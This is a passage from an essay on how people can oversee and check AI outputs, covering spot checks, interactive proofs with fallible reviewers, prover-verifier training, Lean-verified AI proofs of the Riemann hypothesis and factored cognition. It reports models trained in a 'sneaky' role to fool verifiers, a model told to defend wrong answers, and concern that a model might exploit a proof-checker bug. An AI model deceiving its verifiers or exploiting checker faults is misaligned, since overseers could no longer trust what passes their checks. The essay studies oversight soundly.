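| Five rounds of Freivalds's test | 3% | 90% |
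| 299 random checks of the schedule | Just under 5% | 0.2% |
| All 100 requirements, once each | 0% | 13% |

The organiser could reduce false alarms by repeating any check that fails and rejecting the schedule only if it fails twice. If slips were independent, 311 random checks would keep the miss rate below 5%, and a true claim would pass about 88% of the time. But someone who misreads a confusing timetable once may well misread it the same way again.

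Spot checks work better when a false result requires many errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies claims that depend on many human judgments, such as whether each passage of a long contract is acceptable. An earlier result shows that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently check every computation of this kind. If one wrong judgment could change the result, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues prove that efficient checking is possible if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgments are wrong.

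Suppose a result could change only if more than 1% of the judgments were wrong. A dishonest prover would have to misreport more than 1% of them to change the result, and 299 random checks would catch at least one misreport about 95% of the time, whether there were ten thousand judgments or ten million. The full protocol must also establish that the result follows from the judgments, which it does with further interactive proofs.

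Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could overturn would mean little. They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This works for an average rating of a contract's clarity but helps less with the claim that no clause is ruinous. If five people judge each of 10,000 clauses, a dishonest prover can hide a ruinous clause by misreporting three of the 50,000 answers.

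### A protocol for people who make mistakes

Zhang and colleagues adapted interactive proofs to a person questioning a language model, and allowed for errors by both. The claim stays fixed, and a revised answer starts a new review. In each round, the person asks for some detail and checks the reply. If a check fails, they reject the claim. Each passed check multiplies an evidence score that starts at 1. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. If they run out of rounds first, they reject it.

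How much a pass is worth depends on two numbers. One, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The other, *c*, is the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case a slip always lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q),

and each pass divides the score by that figure. For Freivalds's test *q* is 0.5. If *c* is 0.98, the figure is 0.51, and each pass almost doubles the score. With δ set at 5% the score must reach 20, which it does on the fifth pass.

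Their first theorem concerns soundness. If the claim is false, the person will accept it with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it on every bet, at fair odds or worse. Such a gambler can't expect to come out ahead, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

The second theorem concerns completeness, which is the chance that a true claim is accepted. If enough evidence can accumulate in the time available, this chance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. If those chances are 99% and 98% in each round, a true claim is accepted after five rounds at least 86% of the time.

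Neither theorem assumes that rounds are independent, but the value of *c* must hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the model answers accurately but presents the evidence so confusingly that the person misreads it. An average success rate across many reviewers would not show that *c* holds in every case.

A reviewer will often want to pursue whatever looks suspicious, and a dishonest model could steer those questions away from the fault. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the reviewer mix follow-up questions with random checks, but guarantee evidence only for the random ones. This can require many passes. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, it would take 332 passes if every round were a random check, and 1,663 if only a fifth were.

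They also worked out when several small checks are better than one large one. A complete check is exact in principle, but a tired or overloaded reviewer may make a mistake, and the chance of accepting a false claim can then be as high as the chance of that mistake. With small checks, a false claim has to pass every one to be accepted, but so does a true claim, and the reviewer has less effort to spend on each check. Small checks are therefore better only if each is much easier than the large one.

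The paper's numerical example uses matrices with 20 rows and columns, and allows at most a 5% chance of accepting a false product and a 10% chance of rejecting a true one. It assumes that a person multiplying the matrices directly gets the product right 93.8% of the time. The chance of accepting a false product could then be 6.2%, which is above the limit. Five rounds of Freivalds's test with the same total effort reduce that chance to 3.3% and accept a true product at least 91.1% of the time. Four rounds would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones. But the result depends on how hard direct multiplication is. If it is half as demanding as assumed, direct multiplication meets both limits and accepts true products more often than the five rounds do. Nobody has measured these quantities in people.

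### Simulations with models as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues used simulations in which one language model questioned another, with no human participants. Most of the simulations came from an earlier paper by the same three researchers. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), a prover model answered a multiple-choice question and supported its answer with three to five claims that could be checked separately. A verifier model then accepted the answer, rejected it or challenged the weakest claim. The researchers compared the answers that the verifier accepted without revision to all the others.

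On 198 graduate-level science questions, the accepted answers were more accurate:

| Prover and verifier | Accuracy of accepted answers | Accuracy of the rest | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 |

The difference for the Gemini pair could be due to chance. In two further tests, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each question. Haiku accepted 6% of these defences in one test and 9% in the other, where they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model.

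The pattern did not hold on harder questions. On 513 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its approval did not indicate a correct answer. A stronger pair, with GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better. Gemini accepted 73% of right first answers, but it still accepted 37% of wrong ones.

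These verifiers asked whatever questions seemed useful, and nobody knew how likely a question was to expose a false answer, so Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees do not carry over to their models. The simulations still show what can happen when a task is too hard for the verifier. An overseer would need to test such a system on questions of similar difficulty with known answers before using it.

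### Training models to write checkable answers

Developers can also try to make a model's answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

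They then tried training a prover and a verifier against each other. In each round, a small verifier model learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger prover model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, using correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The next round's verifier trained on examples of both. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that fooled the verifier.

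The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgments. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as its training progressed. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from the original model, which got fewer problems right.

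This is encouraging evidence that training against a small model can help people too, but it mainly concerns honest mistakes. The trained model's incorrect solutions in that study came from the prover in its helpful role. Only an earlier pilot, with ten people and a one-minute limit, included sneaky solutions, and participants' accuracy on those fell as training progressed. The participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result is right, the training also produces a model that is better at deceiving hurried readers.

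Making the model legible also made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. With small, older models, the solver answered 57.0% of a set of test problems correctly, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. Their version of OpenAI's method scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

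Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver. It need not describe how the solver reached that answer, but this does little harm in mathematics. When the solver is wrong, the training penalises a translation that the verifier rates as especially convincing.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) extended the approach to longer exchanges. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, they developed a general framework for training a weak, trusted verifier to question one or more strong provers, and tested it on a graph problem and on checking computer code.

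Both OpenAI's method and Kim and Lee's need problems with known answers, because training must reward correct solutions and penalise incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on such problems might carry over to questions without known answers, but they did not test this.

### A policy recommendation

The guarantees of an interactive proof hold only if the claim is definitely true or false and the check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model generates a recommendation that a city charge drivers to enter its centre. The stated reasons are that the charge would cut traffic by 15% and pay for new buses, and that these benefits outweigh the burden on people who have to drive to work.

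Some of this fits the requirements. Officials can compare the traffic counts with the original records and redo the revenue calculation. If the argument cites 60 figures, they can check them all, or just a random sample if a few errors wouldn't matter.

The forecast that traffic will fall by 15% is harder to check. It is either right or wrong, but officials can't carry out any check today that has a known chance of catching an error in it. They could test how well the model's method predicts what happened in cities that already have a charge, but that track record might not apply to their own city.

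The claim that the benefits outweigh the burden may be neither definitely true nor definitely false, and Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their framework. Two officials could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much weight to give a night-shift worker's extra costs. Some philosophers hold that one of them must be mistaken, but even then neither official has a test that would detect the mistake at a known rate.

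A policy also has no complete list of requirements to sample from. Every schedule with a clash violates something on the organiser's list, so checking requirements at random has a known chance of finding the fault. But a policy can fail because of something nobody listed, such as shops moving to the suburbs, and checking the 60 cited figures would not reveal the omission.

Checks can still give officials grounds to object. If the revenue calculation counts the same drivers twice, the case for the buses may fail even if the rest of it is sound. But if all 60 figures are correct, officials still have to decide whether to believe the forecast and whose interests should count for more.

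## Machine-checked proofs that nobody can read

Mathematics avoids most of these difficulties. A theorem is either true or false, and a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to rely on a sample of the steps. But people have argued since the 1970s about whether to accept a proof that only a computer can check.

### The four-colour dispute

Appel and Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map supposes that some map needs five and considers the smallest such map. They argued that this map must contain at least one of a long list of configurations, which are arrangements of neighbouring regions. A computer then showed that if a map with one of these configurations needs five colours, so does some smaller map. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

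In 1979 Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was not a proof in the traditional sense. He held that a proof must convince a rational reader. It must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it themselves. It must also be formalizable, meaning that its steps depend only on logical relations between concepts. He argued that the four-colour proof was not surveyable because mathematicians had filled a gap in it with the result of an experiment, trusting the computer's output much as a physicist trusts an instrument. He concluded that anyone who accepted the theorem had changed what "proof" means.

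Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports a proof that ordinary arithmetic contradicts itself. The proof is too long for anyone to understand beyond its outline. Mathematicians would probably suspect the computer before they gave up arithmetic. That would be a reasonable Moorean response, but very few theorems are as hard to believe as an inconsistency in arithmetic.

Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Mathematicians don't reject a proof because students find it too hard, so he thought they shouldn't reject one because professionals do, although they may criticise it for that. Other philosophers pointed out that mathematicians had always divided proofs into cases, and this proof merely had a great many.

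These replies don't show that Appel and Haken's program was correct. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of such disputes, describes how mathematicians dealt with that worry. Four other mathematicians simplified the proof in 1997 but still needed a computer. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version that the proof assistant Coq could check in its entirety. People could then trust a small, general program that other mathematicians were using to check unrelated theorems, instead of a program written for one theorem.

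### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians use Lean most, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A theorem in Lean has a statement, which is the claim, and a proof, which is the code that supports it. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement.

For a simple claim, the kernel checks the proof by calculation. To prove that 91 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1, an author can supply 7 and 13, and the kernel multiplies them. For longer arguments, Lean treats a proof of "if P, then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. To prove Q, an author applies that function to a proof of P, and the kernel checks that the statement proved matches the one the function requires. If an author applies a theorem about odd primes to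 a number they have only shown to be prime, the kernel rejects the step because the theorem also requires a proof that the number is odd. The kernel can do this without any representation of why the theorem is true.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that authors can use in any new proof.

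The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. A language model can guess, try thousands of dead ends and misdescribe its own method, and the kernel will still reject a false step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that people need to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

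Until recently this security took a lot of effort. Formalizing Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of one million. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which assigns a value to every complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly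 one half.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. Reading it at one minute a line would take about 140 years of full-time work. When announcing the proof, Alpöge put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real one is about 60,000.

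Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and found a similar situation in the full problem. Then Claude, he says, "far outpaced me near the finish line". So even Alpöge, who released the proof, had not worked out all of it.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. They organised their checks around four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

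1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in the kernel?

Each question is a way to contest a proof that nobody has read.

### Is the statement right?

Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The code still compiles because a statement can be well formed without being true.

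Someone would soon notice this mistake, because no proof of the statement would compile. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat himself could prove, Lean would accept a proof. A reader who overlooked the restriction would think that Lean had checked the whole theorem.

The gap can also be much larger than a slip in a definition. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but someone who heard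 that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

Anyone who knows the subject and can read Lean can raise this kind of objection, provided the statement is short. But the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in a library written by AI, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that the code proves it. That is good evidence against a mistake that would make the statement false, like the one in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against one that would make it easier to prove.

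The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. In that version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is one half. A student who has taken complex analysis can compare this with a textbook. For the generalised hypothesis, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they have the intended meaning.

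### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Lean checks a proof by compiling its files, so code that doesn't compile proves nothing. Compiling can take more computing power than most people have. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

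It also matters which files Lean compiles. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells authors to confirm that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a project can compile without errors when that file is left out. Within a day of the Riemann announcement, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files on servers at the University of Waterloo.

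A library can compile and still not prove what it appears to prove. Its author could redefine the zeta function under the same name, so the final theorem looks right but concerns something trivial. The author could also add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes the second trick. Rubinstein found that the Riemann theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

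To rule out the first trick, the Lean community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the statement. Two independent tools then compared that file with what Alpöge's library proves and found an exact match. An objector can run these tests without knowing any number theory.

### Is the proof valid?

The last possibility is a fault in the kernel. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that AI had helped to produce. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same fault to "prove" any statement, including the Riemann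 hypothesis.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, August 1, 2026) traces the fault to how the kernel handled certain definitions nested inside others. Some of the information supplied with a definition was missing from the version the kernel examined, so the kernel never checked it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

A separate checker called nanoda should have caught the false proof, but an unrelated bug made a week-old version accept the expression that Lean's kernel had skipped. De Moura concludes that checking with a second program still works, since it took two distinct bugs to defeat both, but that users need current versions. A second checker protects well against accidents, because unrelated bugs will rarely let the same false proof through, but less well against someone who searches for a proof that fits the bugs in both. Kumar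 thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) reported in *Riemann con leche* not having seen a model attempt this unless asked to. Even so, Breitner worked with Claude on con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own reliability. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

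Some trust remains necessary. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The two versions are unlikely to share a bug of that kind. The approach is also somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. But a false Riemann proof would have to get past both con-leche and the official kernel, so a fault in the official kernel alone would not be enough.

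All of these checkers accepted the Riemann proof, as did several that third parties wrote in other languages. They examined an inert export of the proof, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. In Rubinstein's run, nanoda checked the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and intermediate results) that the main theorems depend on.

If the proof had been wrong, these tests would very probably have exposed the error. People could therefore contest the proof from the day Alpöge released it, although nobody could follow it. Without knowing how the argument worked, they could look for a wrong definition, an extra axiom or a faulty kernel, and they looked and found none.

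### Whether correctness is enough

Many mathematicians were still dissatisfied. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. In their view, proofs are special because they give people reasons that don't depend on anyone's testimony. A mathematician may trust a colleague's theorem in practice but can in principle check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes. Such proofs are usually said to work anyway because someone could convert them into complete formal ones, which makes the formal proof look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of formal proofs from AI should lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

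Versions of this view are older than Lean. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that confidence in a theorem comes from a social process in which people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. Buzzard seems to share some of this concern, even though he wrote the tests that the Riemann proof passed. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes his comment that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

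Hales prioritizes a different value, the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer or cryptographer who relies on a theorem needs it to be true, whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. Human checking of long proofs has often fallen short of that standard. After years of work, the referees of Hales's original Kepler proof could say only that they were 99% certain of it.

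*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), an earlier paper that Duede co-wrote, supports part of Hales's position. It argues that people can't gain a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on observation) directly from the output of an opaque system such as a language model. But if the output is a formal proof and people understand mathematically what the checker does, they can know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. This argument also answers Tymoczko, who thought that relying on a computer turned mathematics into an experiment. The paper is consistent with the 2026 essay, because a person can know that a theorem is true and still lack what De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof.

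Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, is less willing to call this knowledge. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Friedman reports believing results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A person who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture one that meets it in three, and will become convinced by failing. Friedman also cites the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a person who only receives its certificate has not taken part in the dialogue.

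Friedman is right that most people who accept the Riemann proof are trusting others. The same was true of Fermat's Last Theorem long before Claude formalised it, since only specialists could follow Andrew Wiles's proof. Lean is also an unusual authority, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat its checks, and a single reproducible failure would count against it however many experts disagreed. But specialists, who could once have checked such a proof by following it, now depend on the certificate too.

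A human skeptic can also question things that Lean doesn't check, such as whether a definition is the useful one or whether the method would work for a related problem. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a still more general form of the hypothesis. Someone who knows only that the checkers accepted the proof has little basis for judging that expectation.

### Whether understanding will follow

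People immediately began working out the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the proof into 14 components. The hard part is an upper bound on a sum that measures how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. The bound has to hold only over certain ranges of numbers, but such ranges must keep occurring however far one goes. A zero with a real part above one half would eventually contradict the bound, so no such zero exists. The zeta function also has a symmetry that pairs any zero on one side of one half with a zero on the other, so the remaining zeros must have a real part of exactly one half.

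A mathematician can follow that outline, but the proof of the bound is much harder to follow. Rubinstein used Claude and other models to write a guide in the style of classical number theory, which had reached 265 pages by November 22. The guide reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. The new version has about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. At one minute a line, a person could read it in about eight months. The first version was evidently far longer than it needed to be, as Alpöge had suspected.

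In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that a proof becomes easier to understand as it gets shorter relative to a library of familiar definitions and theorems. If so, AI could search for comprehensible proofs by searching for short ones. Sernau's project only partly supports this, because its edition meant for readers has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact edition. Past a certain point, cutting lines seems to make a proof harder to read.

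*Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic and predicts that certified proofs will accumulate much faster than anyone can understand them. The Riemann hypothesis is a poor test of that prediction because it is the most famous problem in mathematics, so many people wanted to explain its proof. Most of the results that OpenAI released in October will attract far fewer readers. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) adds that once machines can both write and check proofs, funders may conclude they no longer need to pay for human understanding.

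An explanation written for human readers may not match the formal proof, a problem the Riemann proof avoided by having no paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, which came with both a written argument and a Lean proof, and finds that the two don't correspond. The Lean proof can still be correct, but it gives readers no assurance about the written argument. The paper also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate every written argument into Lean, though this doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation. A readable guide to the Riemann proof could also describe a different argument from the one the checkers accepted. Readers would have to contest the guide by ordinary means, as they did with a 940-page human-written draft that met objections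 within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

### Premises that cannot be formalised

Most arguments that matter to overseers depend on premises that no one can prove from mathematics alone. Suppose officials ask a model to write its case for the driving charge in Lean. The model can define traffic, revenue and cost, and prove that the benefits exceed the burden under certain conditions. But it can't prove that traffic will fall by 15%, so it has to assume this.

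This would still help, because Lean could list every assumption behind the conclusion. The pharmacist who objected to the advice about two drugs had to notice an unstated assumption, that evidence from tablets also applies to injections. In a formal version, the conclusion would not follow without that assumption, so the model would have to write it down. People could then find the assumption on the list and dispute it, without needing the expertise to notice that it was missing. Officials could argue about the twenty assumptions at the start without reading the million lines of reasoning that follow.

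Officials could even refute the list of assumptions without judging any single one. If the assumptions contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept a proof of whatever the model was asked to support. Officials could have a second model look for a contradiction. If it found one, the kernel could confirm it, and the proof would no longer support the charge.

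Checking a proof by machine makes its steps certain but does not reduce doubt about its assumptions. A small doubt about each of the twenty assumptions can add up to a large doubt about the whole list, just as small doubts about the steps of a long argument can add up.

The definitions cause even more trouble. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) reports that people can essentially trust AI to fill in a Lean proof once they have the right formal statement. Definitions require much more trust, because there is no unambiguous way to check that a formal definition captures an informal concept. Mathematicians had agreed on what the zeta function is long before anyone wrote it in Lean, but a city has no agreed definition of a fair burden. If the model defines the burden as the average cost per resident, a large cost to a few night-shift workers has almost no effect on the result. If it defines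 the burden as the cost to whoever loses most, the same charge may fail. The kernel would accept a valid proof under either definition, so the officials would mainly disagree about Buzzard's first question, which was the easiest to answer for the Riemann hypothesis.

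## Splitting an argument into steps a person can judge

People can form a view on questions that a proof assistant can't judge, such as whether traffic will fall by 15% or whether a burden is fair. But an AI system could produce an argument that depends on thousands of these questions, more than any one person has time to consider. Some researchers have therefore proposed dividing the work, so that each person judges one small part and nobody has to follow the whole argument.

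### From a hard question to a tree of easier ones

The research organisation Ought called this approach factored cognition. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes to answer a difficult question, but can hand parts of it to 100 equally capable assistants who also have 15 minutes each. If each assistant has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, a million people work at the lowest level. Together they put in 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work, although no one spends more than 15 minutes on the problem.

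Nobody could hire a million assistants for every question. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed using copies of a model instead. Their method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person splits a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
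4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly.

At first the model's answers are useless, and the person can answer only questions that need no help. The model learns to answer those questions, the person uses its help to answer slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to know the correct answers to the hard questions in advance. The method works only if a person coordinating several copies of the model does at least slightly better than one copy alone.

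Christiano and colleagues tested this on five computational puzzles. In one, the model was given a table that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item ends up after many moves. To find where 32 moves lead, one can ask where 16 lead, then where another 16 lead from there. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a program split the questions, so the results don't show whether people can split realistic problems.

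### A tree for a bridge

Suppose a model recommends a design for a road bridge and supports the claim "this bridge is safe" with three subclaims. Four judges each see one part of the argument:

| Judge | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main claim and subclaims A, B and C, without their evidence | Is the bridge safe if A, B and C are true? |
| 2 | A: "The heaviest load will be 400 tonnes", with a survey showing that at most ten 40-tonne lorries fit on the bridge | Does the survey support A? |
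| 3 | B: "The bridge can carry a load of 500 tonnes", with a strength calculation | Does the calculation support B? |
| 4 | C: "The ground will support the foundations", with results from twelve boreholes | Do the results support C? |

If any judge answers no, the overseer rejects the argument or asks for more detail. If the strength calculation is too long for one judge, the model can split it into a separate claim for each girder. The tree also makes the argument easier to contest. A geologist who thinks the boreholes are in the wrong places only has to convince judge 4, and doesn't have to assess the claims about lorries or girders.

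This approach assumes that an argument is valid as a whole if every step is valid when judged alone, and that people can judge the knowledge in an AI system once the system has set it out in steps.

### Correct steps and a wrong conclusion

All four judges could say yes to an unsafe bridge. The survey measures only the load from traffic, which is 400 tonnes. The strength calculation shows that the girders can carry 500 tonnes in total, but that total has to include the bridge's own weight of 300 tonnes. When the bridge is fully loaded, the girders would have to hold up 700 tonnes. Judges 2 and 3 are both right about the evidence in front of them. Judge 1 sees a load of 400 tonnes and a limit of 500, and has no reason to suspect that "load" means two different things.

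Definitions would prevent this mistake. If A said "load from traffic" and B said "total load", judge 1 could ask what the bridge weighs. Lean would enforce the distinction by rejecting a proof about traffic load for a theorem about total load. In English, someone has to notice that a word needs defining, and a person who reads both branches is best placed to do so. Every definition also adds to what each judge must read, which splitting the argument was meant to reduce.

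A clearly worded tree can also fail if its branches depend on the same unproven assumption. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine AI systems writing ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model has no hidden goals. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, together they could provide little more evidence than one.

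Ten judges could each assess one paper correctly and still leave the overseer far too confident. To combine their verdicts properly, someone has to know which assumptions the papers share, and nobody can learn that from a single paper. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including iterated amplification, cannot satisfactorily combine uncertain answers whose errors are related.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

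*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders and colleagues at Ought, 2020) tested whether people who saw only single steps could jointly recognise a bad argument. The arguments were about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. A staff member read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations. A second person, who had also read the review, added quotations that counted against each step.

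Participants saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance at guessing whether it was true.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates:

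| Estimate used for each step | Minimum needed to pass | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 23% | 42% | 91% |
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 38% | 90% |
| A quarter of the way up from the lowest | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| The middle one | 75% | 25% | 60% |

Under the best rule, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Saunders and colleagues chose that rule after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new arguments. Under the last two rules, passing was only weak evidence that a claim was true, since about half of all the claims were true. The underlying problem was that people gave very different estimates for the same step.

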